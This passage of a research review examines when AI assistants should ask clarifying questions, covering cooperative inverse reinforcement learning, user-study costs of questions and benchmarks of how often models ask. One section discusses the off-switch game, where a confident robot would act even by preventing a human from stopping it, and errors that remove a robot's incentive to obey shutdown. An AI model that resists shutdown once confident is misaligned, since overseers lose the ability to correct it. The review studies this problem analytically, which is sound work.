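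Suppose a paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the true value is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If both instead treat making one of each as a signal that the two items are close in value, the human makes one of each, worth 1 point, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's output is worth 0.02 points less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as if the robot weren't there is not always the best way to teach it.

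They also show that the game reduces to a POMDP in which the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an exponentially faster way to solve such games and drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) contrasts assistants, which learn what the user wants while acting, with systems that first learn a reward function and then act on it. An assistant can postpone a question until the answer matters. For example, a robot that doesn't know which pie the user wants can make the dough first and ask about the filling later. A travel assistant can also book the hotel while it waits to hear which flight the user prefers.

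### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

The same reasoning explains why an uncertain robot might let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that can act immediately or let a human decide whether it should. Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the human always allows good plans and stops bad ones, deferring is worth 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the EVOI of the human's decision.

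Now suppose the robot is 99% sure the plan is good and believes the human judges wrongly one time in ten. Acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so the robot goes ahead even if it has to prevent the human from stopping it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers only because it expects to learn something, so it stops deferring once it has taken in all the evidence it thinks is useful.

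The robot's deference depends on uncertainty that the human can reduce. In the paperclip example, the robot receives no more information after the human's turn, so it acts on its average estimate of θ even if it is still uncertain.

An assistant whose confidence is justified has no reason to keep asking, but the objection is mainly about assistants that are confident and wrong. Suppose a user cares most about refundable tickets, and flight A was the refundable one on all their past trips. An assistant that considers only P and D may reach p = 0.999 for P. This time A is non-refundable, and the user rejects it. If the assistant treats the rejection as evidence for D that is wrong one time in ten, p falls only to 0.991. It will still book A after a second rejection, and after a third it will switch to C, which may not be refundable either.

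A second reply is that designers should give the assistant a broad prior and allow for changing preferences. In the original game, θ is fixed, so evidence about it accumulates indefinitely. If the assistant assumes that users switch between P and D before one trip in a hundred, p can't start a trip above 0.99, however long the record is. But this doesn't help a user whose preference is missing from the list.

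*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that errors in the robot's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, so that even if the prior is wrong, the system still obeys as long as, for instance, one small, verified component works correctly. A travel assistant could have a fixed rule to cancel any booking the user rejects and to confirm every non-refundable purchase, regardless of the calculated expected value of information (EVOI). Some of those confirmations will be unnecessary, and the designer has to decide in advance which actions need them.

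## What clarifying questions cost users

The flight calculations subtract 1 point for each question, but that point stands for several kinds of loss. A question takes time and effort to answer and can break the user's concentration on other work. Some users give up before they get a result, some answer incorrectly, and some check the result less carefully after answering a question about it.

### Time and patience

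Early tests of systems that ask questions mostly used simulated users, who answered everything correctly and never got tired. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested one on people. Each participant read the description of an Amazon product, which then disappeared from the screen. The system tried to find the product by asking whether certain features were relevant to it. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", saw the sixteen best matches after each reply, and could stop whenever they liked.

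With 53 participants, the system replaced any wrong reply with the right one from the product description. With another 48, it used the replies as given.

| | System corrects replies | System uses replies as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product (average) | 11.4 | 21 |
| Time per reply (average) | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Wrong replies | 17% | 12% |
| "Not sure" replies | 10% | 10% |
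| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The first group spent roughly 80 seconds answering questions to find a product, and the second spent 130. Wrong answers pushed the right product down the list, so the second group had to answer more questions, and more of its members gave up.

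These numbers are probably higher than an ordinary assistant could expect, because the researchers paid the participants and gave them a definite product to find. A user who has asked a chatbot for a flight can close the window instead of answering a question.

### Wrong replies

Participants had just read the product description, so their mistakes did not come from unformed preferences. They answered a few questions wrong almost every time, which suggests that the wording was at fault. The share of wrong replies stayed about the same throughout a conversation, so tiredness does not explain the mistakes. Response time is of little use to developers for spotting mistakes, because wrong replies took about as long as right ones (7.1 seconds against 6.6). "Not sure" replies took longer, at 10.8 seconds.

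Suppose that, as in the first group, 73% of the flight assistant's users answer correctly, 17% answer wrongly and 10% aren't sure. At p = 0.5, the assistant books A or B according to the reply, and C for users who aren't sure. The average result is 0.73 × 10 + 0.17 × 2 + 0.10 × 7, or about 8.3. Asking is then only 1.3 points better than booking C without asking, compared with 3 points if every reply were right.

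### Poorly chosen questions

Bing has shown some users a clarifying question with clickable answers above the search results. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed people's ratings of such questions in two datasets. People rated questions about a particular aspect of the topic highly. They judged "What would you like to know about …?" to be good 94% of the time in one dataset and 75% in the other. They judged "Who are you shopping for?" to be good only 57% of the time.

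The evidence on wording is limited, because one of the datasets contains only 22 different questions. "What are you trying to do?" was always rated good in that dataset and never in the other. The results for the number of answers offered are more consistent, with two-answer questions getting the lowest share of good ratings in both datasets. In the dataset with more ratings, the share rose from 65% with two answers to 85% with five. An assistant that offers only "price" and "time" as answers may leave out what the user cares about.

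Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that good questions improved search performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues studied several questions in a row. Their 89 participants did search tasks such as planning a visit to Bellevue, Washington. For that task, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

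| Questions shown | Relevant pages found | Session time | Relevant pages per minute | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 67 seconds | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| Good ones only | 3.0 | 90 seconds | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| Poor ones only | 2.2 | 69 seconds | 1.9 | 3.00 |
| One with every search, whatever its quality | 2.2 to 2.5 | 102 to 109 seconds | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.17 to 3.32 |

People who saw a question with every search found slightly more than people who saw none, but took more than 50% longer. When a good question followed a poor one in the same session, average satisfaction was still only 3.04, so one poor question may make users think less of later ones.

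The paper doesn't mark these differences in satisfaction or in pages found as statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. They also conflict with the 2023 study's results on middling questions. People who saw only middling questions rated their satisfaction 3.63, almost as high as with good questions, but found fewer relevant pages than people who saw no questions.

### Answering questions or writing instructions

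If a model doesn't ask questions, users have to describe what they want on their own, which also takes effort. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment with 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks the user questions and then uses the transcript to predict what the user would want in new cases.

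Participants had up to five minutes to express their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph. Others talked with GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or gave them concrete cases to judge. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each of several new cases. The researchers measured how much, and how quickly, the information raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers.

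Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study had too few participants to establish this for the moral question. Across all kinds of questions, GATE did better in seven of ten comparisons. Participants generally found answering no more mentally demanding than writing, and they found yes-or-no questions and concrete cases easier.

Some of the effort of answering a question replaces effort the user would have spent writing. In the user study of CollabLLM, a model trained to work with people over several turns, users spent less time overall. But the GATE experiment compared two ways of explaining a preference for up to five minutes. Someone who wants a flight may have intended to type only ten words, so most of the effort of answering is extra for them.

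### Interruptions

A clarifying question that takes seven seconds to answer can lose the user far more time if they have turned to something else. This matters most with coding agents, which may work alone for a long time before they stop to ask. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reports findings by Meyer and colleagues that programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when they are fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when they are working on architecture or security. Those figures cover interruptions in general, and a programmer who is only waiting for the agent has much less to recover from.

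When an assistant asks can therefore matter more than how many questions it asks. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code. The developers engaged with 52% of suggestions that appeared at natural breaks, such as after they committed a set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, such as after they rejected an edit. Suggestions are easier to ignore than questions because the assistant doesn't need a reply to continue, so these rates may not apply to questions.

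*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a programming assistant built on similar principles. It offers help when the programmer finishes a block of code, runs the program or has been idle for 30 seconds. Each time the programmer ignores an offer made during an idle spell, the assistant waits 30 seconds longer before the next one. A travel assistant could likewise save a minor question about seats until the user comes back to pay.

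Many programmers do want agents to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When instructions were ambiguous, 57% wanted the agent to pause, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical code. Developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task were more likely to want it to pause when instructions were ambiguous (66%, against 40% of the others). These are stated preferences, and developers might feel differently after a day of frequent pauses.

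Agents that don't ask also take up their users' time. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction. Clarifying questions would not have prevented all of those corrections, because an agent can understand a task and still write faulty code.

Users may answer frequent requests without reading them. In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A request for permission differs from a question about preferences, and the survey can't show that frequent requests caused the careless approvals. But Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings. An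 assistant that asks about every detail may get equally careless replies.

### Less checking after questions

*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) cites a study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a question improved the result. A recent experiment suggests that satisfaction can also accompany a new risk.

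In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) studied how clarifying questions affect the way people check an assistant's answer. They gave each of 180 participants three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing an apartment, planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response, and the other half got the response straight away.

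Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In the smart-lock task, for example, one part required installation within a week but left open whether the user or someone else would install the lock. The two questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts.

The researchers prepared all the responses in advance, with one paragraph for each part. Every participant saw one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. The faulty paragraphs still respected the participant's stated preference. For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so in which a bracket took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the response with the list of requirements. They then either accepted the response unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted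 changed and wrote a request.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Average time on the evaluation page | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | Yes |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
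| Faulty paragraphs not marked for change | 57% | 66% | No |
| Faults named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults that participants later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Responses for which participants opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered questions spent less time on the response and accepted it more often, whether or not it was faulty. They also did worse on every measure of noticing and naming faults, but these differences were not statistically significant, possibly because the experiment was too small.

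Participants in the question group accepted 60% of responses with a fault in a part that a question had covered, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. They named 23% of the faults in the parts covered by a question and 37% of the others. They spent about as long on both kinds of response, and the number of faults they later said they had noticed did not differ significantly. The group without questions accepted 39% of faulty responses, which is close to the 43%, so most of the question group's extra acceptance of faulty responses involved faults in parts that a question had covered.

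The questions also had benefits. Participants who answered them felt that the assistant understood their requirements better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9). They requested a different option as a matter of taste after 11% of responses, compared with 19% in the other group. They felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7). Ratings of trust, the response's usefulness and the mental effort of evaluating it did not differ significantly.

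The experiment can't show that asking questions made people less careful. In the question group, the responses followed each participant's choices on two of the three parts, while the other group got options picked at random. People have good reason to accept a response that suits them better, which may explain much of the rise in acceptance of correct responses. The better fit could also have made a faulty paragraph look right. Zheng and colleagues consider both asking and personalisation plausible explanations and say their data can't separate the two. An experiment could do so by giving some participants equally personalised responses based on what the assistant already knew about them, without asking questions.

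The participants also had nothing at stake in the decisions, and every planted fault was a broken requirement. The researchers chose this kind of fault because others were even harder to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and one found a statement that contradicted its source.

A user might tell the flight assistant that price matters most, get the cheapest flight, and overlook that it lands after their meeting. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own answers more thoroughly on the topics it has asked about, since users may check those less. It could also ask the user to compare the final itinerary with their requirements, though this would take more of their time.

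### Questions that shape the preference

Calculating what a question is worth assumes that the user had a preference before the assistant asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects which preference they construct.

The best-known evidence is preference reversal. Researchers offer people two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the riskier one. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), who suspected a flaw in psychologists' earlier experiments, found the same reversals when they paid participants according to their decisions.

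Similarly, a user asked to choose between flights A and B might take the cheap one. But if asked how much they would pay to save seven hours, the same user might name more than the difference in fare. The first answer is evidence for P and the second for D, so an assistant that asked only one of the questions would not discover the conflict.

Other researchers reply that some preferences are stable. Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that people also have inherent preferences, which they may discover only when they try something. Experience probably also makes people less sensitive to how a question is worded. Someone who flies every week, unlike a first-time traveller, has felt the effects of both long journeys and high fares.

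Li and colleagues' GATE experiment offers some evidence on whether a language model's questions change people's judgments. People who had answered GPT-4's questions showed no shift in how they judged the new cases, compared with people who had written a paragraph about their preferences. However, the experiment compared the share of each group that said yes, so individual changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Writing a paragraph might also have shaped people's views, and no group judged the cases without first describing its preferences.

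One participant in the same experiment wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant may have had a stable preference and described it badly, or may have decided only on seeing the example. Either way, the written rule was a worse guide to what the participant wanted than their judgement of a concrete case.

Questions can also bring up things that users had not considered, as participants in the GATE experiment reported. A traveller who learns from a question that the cheap ticket is non-refundable may start to care about refunds. Few people would call this change in preference manipulation, but a question that mentions only the cheap ticket's drawbacks is harder to defend. In each of their questions, Zheng and colleagues gave both options a benefit and a drawback so that neither looked like the right answer.

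### Which costs fit into the calculation

An EVOI calculation can include a cost only if the designer can convert it into points of utility. Time is the easiest to convert. In the earlier example, flight A costs €90 and flight B costs €240. For a price-minded user who cares only about the fare, the 8-point gap between the flights corresponds to €150, so a point is worth about €19. If the user values their time at €20 an hour, a seven-second reply costs them 4 cents, or 0.002 points. An interruption that wastes 15 minutes costs €5, or about 0.27 points.

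The 1-point penalty in the earlier examples therefore equals almost an hour of this user's time. If the user lost only seven seconds and replies were always right, the assistant should ask whenever p is between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. When less is at stake, as in the choice between two synonyms in an email, even seven seconds may be too much.

The calculation should include the error rate of replies, which can matter more than time. If 12% of replies are wrong, the question about price and time has no value once p is above 0.92.

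An assistant can treat abandonment as another possible outcome of asking. At p = 0.7, booking A immediately is worth 7.6. If users who answer get 10 and users who leave get 0, ignoring the time spent on the reply, asking is better as long as fewer than 24% of users leave. A developer can estimate that share by asking some users and not others, then comparing how many in each group complete a booking. Counting unanswered questions isn't enough, because some users would have left anyway.

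Mental effort has no agreed unit. Researchers usually measure it with ratings from 1 to 7, and there is no standard way to convert these into seconds or euros. The GATE paper defines an objective that is a weighted sum of the user's effort and the model's prediction errors, but it doesn't specify the weights. In its experiment, it instead compares methods over a fixed length of time.

Estimating the loss from reduced scrutiny requires several more assumptions. Suppose one response in ten breaks a requirement, and accepting such a response loses the user 20 points. At the acceptance rates Zheng and colleagues found, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.39 × 20 = 0.78 points without questions and 0.1 × 0.52 × 20 = 1.04 points with them. The difference of 0.26 points is about as large as the loss from the 15-minute interruption. It would shrink if the assistant made fewer mistakes. The acceptance rates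 also come from a single experiment that didn't isolate the effect of asking.

There is no agreed way to measure a change in the preference itself either, and more data would not provide one. EVOI scores the final booking with the user's utility function. If a user was leaning towards the fast flight and a question makes them want the cheap one, flight A is worth 2 by the old function and 10 by the new one, and the designer has to decide which value to use.

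## How often current language models ask, and when they should

In some published tests, language models almost never ask a clarifying question, even when a request has several meanings. In others, they ask when they already have enough information to act. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers presented the task.

### Answering without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose questions people have marked as clear or ambiguous. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, in the way that "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each version of the film. The models first answered the questions, then in a separate test judged only whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano checked each response from the first test for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

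Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%. No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of these questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
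| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. The models' judgements only partly support this, because several models called most questions ambiguous whether or not they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 best separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, with a gap of about 24 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 14B asked for clarification more than most models, but no more often when a question was ambiguous than when it was clear.

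When the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models gave more correct answers and asked even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. A travel assistant could likewise treat flight search results as enough to choose a flight, even though the fares and times of flights A, B and C don't show which one the user prefers.

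The researchers told the models to answer, which probably discouraged questions. The classification also had no category for hedges, so a response that named the actress in each version of *Annie* counted as a direct answer. The 95% therefore includes both guesses and lists of possible answers. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026.

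### Asking when one action is already best

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported the opposite problem in newer models. Their benchmark applies the shared-action test to problems small enough for a program to solve exactly, so no person or model has to judge whether a question was necessary. The problems involve choosing an apartment, scheduling a meeting, allocating objects, and pairing up two groups of people. In each, the model must either act, ask about a preference, ask about the group's decision rule, or relax a constraint.

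The tasks come in matched pairs. In one pair, four residents rank four apartments, and the group wants the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is as high as possible. Apartment 1 is the best choice because nobody ranks it last, while every other apartment is ranked last by at least one resident. In one task, the model isn't told whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3. Apartment 1 is best either way, so the model should choose it. In the other task, the model isn't told whether that resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2. If the resident prefers apartment 2, apartment 1 drops to last on their list and apartment 2 becomes the best choice, so the model should ask. A model that asks whenever a preference is missing gets only one of the two tasks right.

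Other pairs vary the decision rule or the constraints. With a maximum rent of 10,000 and a maximum commute of 18 minutes, one apartment qualifies and the model should choose it. If the maximum rent is 7,000 instead, none qualifies, and the model should propose raising one of the limits.

The main test had 4,320 tasks. In half of them, the model should have acted immediately.

| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or relaxed a constraint |
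|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.25% | 76.39% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 failures, 303 came on tasks where it should have acted. In the flight example, this would be like asking whether price or time matters more when the fourth flight, which is best on both, is available.

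A model might ask because it failed to find the shared action, rather than because it is too cautious. Finding that action takes some calculation, and the models did worst on allocation and pairing, where each action is a set of assignments. But GPT-6 Astra was about as accurate on problems of size eight (92.8%) as on problems of size four (92.2%), so the amount of calculation probably isn't the whole explanation.

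Whether needless questions matter more than missed ones depends on how much the user loses from each. In the flight example at p = 0.5, a needless question loses the user 1 point. A missed question loses 2, because the user gets flight C, worth 7, instead of a flight worth 10 minus the 1 point for asking. At those values, GPT-6 Astra's needless questions would do far more harm than its missed ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would do about equal harm. If a question took only seven seconds of the user's time, missed questions would be the larger problem for both models.

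GPT-6 Astra had little trouble using replies. In a follow-up test of 540 tasks that required a question or a relaxed constraint, it reached a correct final action in 99%.

### Stating the required output

The original prompts were vague about what an answer should contain. For example, they described the question field as a "structured clarification object when applicable". Li and colleagues compared them with a version that listed the permitted decisions and specified the contents of every field. A question about preferences, for instance, had to name the person and the two options to compare.

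This comparison used a separate set of 540 pairs. The two tasks in each pair were alike in features a model might use as a shortcut, such as the number of solutions under each possible preference. With the exact instructions, the share of pairs GPT-6 Astra got right rose from 76.67% to 98.33% overall, and from 44% to 98% on preference pairs alone. Claude Sonnet 5's overall score rose from 77% to 87%.

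Unreadable output can't explain the gain, because the checker could read all but one of GPT-6 Astra's 1,080 responses to the original prompts. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to name the missing comparison is more likely to check whether it affects the choice. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. On 1,080 pairs from the main benchmark, the exact instructions raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 86% to 89%. Also requesting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised it to 95%. Once the instructions were exact, reminding the model that it could ask or relax a constraint made little difference.

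The smaller gain on the main benchmark suggests the jump to 98.33% is not typical, but the method is easy to copy. For example, a developer could have a travel assistant write down the best flight under P and under D before it decides whether to ask.

### Why the two studies disagree

Su and Cardie told models to answer and let them write freely, so nothing in the task suggested asking. Li and colleagues offered asking as one of four choices and named the missing preference in their prompts. Su and Cardie's own results show a similar difference. GPT-4o asked about only 0.5% of the ambiguous questions when it had to answer, but labelled 62% of the clear questions ambiguous when it had to choose a label.

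The two studies also have different standards for when a clarifying question is needed. AmbigQA marks a question as ambiguous if it has several readings, even if nearly everyone who asks it means the same one. In Li and colleagues' problems, the prompt states every option and rule, so a program can prove that a clarifying question is unnecessary. Nobody can prove this for "Who played Annie?". Assuming the user means the best-known film might satisfy most users, but the AmbigQA labels don't record how many.

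The age of the models may also contribute, and no model appears in both studies. Neither study measures how often a model asks in ordinary use.

### Longer conversations

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 6,120 simulated conversations of two or three turns. Each conversation began with an ambiguous request, and at every turn the model had to choose between asking and answering. GPT-4.1 asked after 78% of the opening requests, compared with 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. The requests were different, but giving the model an explicit choice probably explains much of the gap.

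Some of the requests, such as "Recommend a good movie", left a preference open. The models asked a clarifying question in response to between 59% (DeepSeek-V3) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these. The benchmark counts only asking as correct, although many users might prefer a list of three films to a question.

The simulated user then replied in one of six ways. The model should answer if the reply is precise or the user refuses to clarify. It should ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

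| Model | Correct after a precise reply | Correct after a vague reply | Correct after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 73.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, especially later in a conversation. By the third turn, which only the four kinds of unhelpful user reached, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 56% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 21%. But the table also shows many cases where models asked when they shouldn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after most precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after 85% of refusals, which could reasonably annoy a user who had said "just pick one".

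Luo and colleagues improved these decisions without retraining the models. Their system tracks what information is missing or contradictory and predicts which of six types the user is. It raised the share of right choices by Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 88% after replies, and from 44% to 82% after refusals. Each simulated user belonged to one of six fixed types, so real users would probably be harder to predict.

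### Coding agents

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested coding agents on 500 real software problems from GitHub. GPT-4o shortened each problem's description, leaving out important details. It also played the user, answering the agents' questions based on the full description.

The researchers gave each agent either the full or the shortened description and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. A neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear. A stronger one said asking was critical to success.

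| Model | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Missed questions, neutral prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt | Missed questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate in both respects. It led Llama 3.1 70B to ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek-V2 to ask less, and it had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked. Developers therefore can't assume a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

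When the researchers required the agents to ask, every model solved significantly more of the shortened problems, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 solved up to 80% as many as with the full descriptions, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 61% as many.

The number of questions mattered less than what the agents asked. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they solved similar shares of the problems. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. A travel assistant can do the same by looking up a meeting time in the user's calendar and asking only whether price or time matters more to the user.

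Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. The shortened descriptions also contain less technical detail than programmers' real unclear reports, so the gaps should have been easier to notice.

### How people handle ambiguity

People leave many ambiguities unresolved. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft task in which an "architect" tells a "builder" how to assemble coloured blocks. Builders often asked about missing details, such as the colour of a block, but almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase such as "the red end" referred to. They often placed the blocks first and then checked with a question such as "like that?".

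The researchers gave the same conversations to several language models, up to the point where the builder had to respond. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 phrases that could refer to more than one place or object, and the human builders asked about none. The researchers had instructed the models in the prompt that they must ask if an instruction might be unclear, so the comparison doesn't show what the models would do by default. Most of the models were also small, and none was newer than early 2025.

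The builders' approach is like showing a user a draft booking and waiting for a correction. It suits a task in which anyone can move a block in seconds, but it sometimes failed even there. One builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work. At the same point in the task, a model asked which of two positions the architect meant. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether such questions would have saved time overall.

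### What developers tell their models

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more specific guidance for agents, using the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. It says that to avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says agents should also fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects.

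This guidance is close to pivotal uncertainty. Searching for flights is useful whether P or D is true, so the assistant can start without asking. Buying a non-refundable ticket is good under one hypothesis and bad under the other. But the guidance sets no threshold for asking, so it doesn't settle whether an assistant at p = 0.9 should buy flight A or ask first. Two models that both follow it could ask at very different rates.

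### How often agents ask in practice

The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysis of questions covers 500,000 sessions, according to a caption reproduced by MarketNews. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) reports that, on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones.

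Many of these stops had little to do with unclear requests. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice of approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. If those shares also hold for the most complex goals, Claude Code offered a choice in about 6% of turns and asked about a vague request in about 2%. The most common stop was therefore closer to offering a slate of options than to asking an open question.

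These rates can't show whether Claude Code asked at the right times. Of people's interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context, some of which Claude Code might have obtained earlier by asking. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, but fewer interventions could also mean that people were checking the agent's work less.

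A developer could count needless questions by having the agent record what it would do without a reply and comparing that with what it does after the reply. If replies seldom change the plan, the agent is asking too often. Questions the agent should have asked but didn't are harder to find, because users would have to notice a wrong assumption and report it.

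## Training models to choose among answering, hedging and asking

Language models may answer too readily because of how developers train them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Suppose p = 0.5 and a rater scores the flight assistant's reply by what the user has right after it. Booking C earns 7 points, and asking whether price or time matters more earns nothing, because the user still has no flight. A rater who also saw the next turn would give the question 9 points (10 for the right flight minus 1 for the interruption).

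Herlihy and colleagues made this argument in 2024. They added that raters have to guess what the user wanted and may like long answers that cover every possibility more than users do. They offered this as a conjecture, since they did not retrain a model on different ratings.

### Choosing a type of reply

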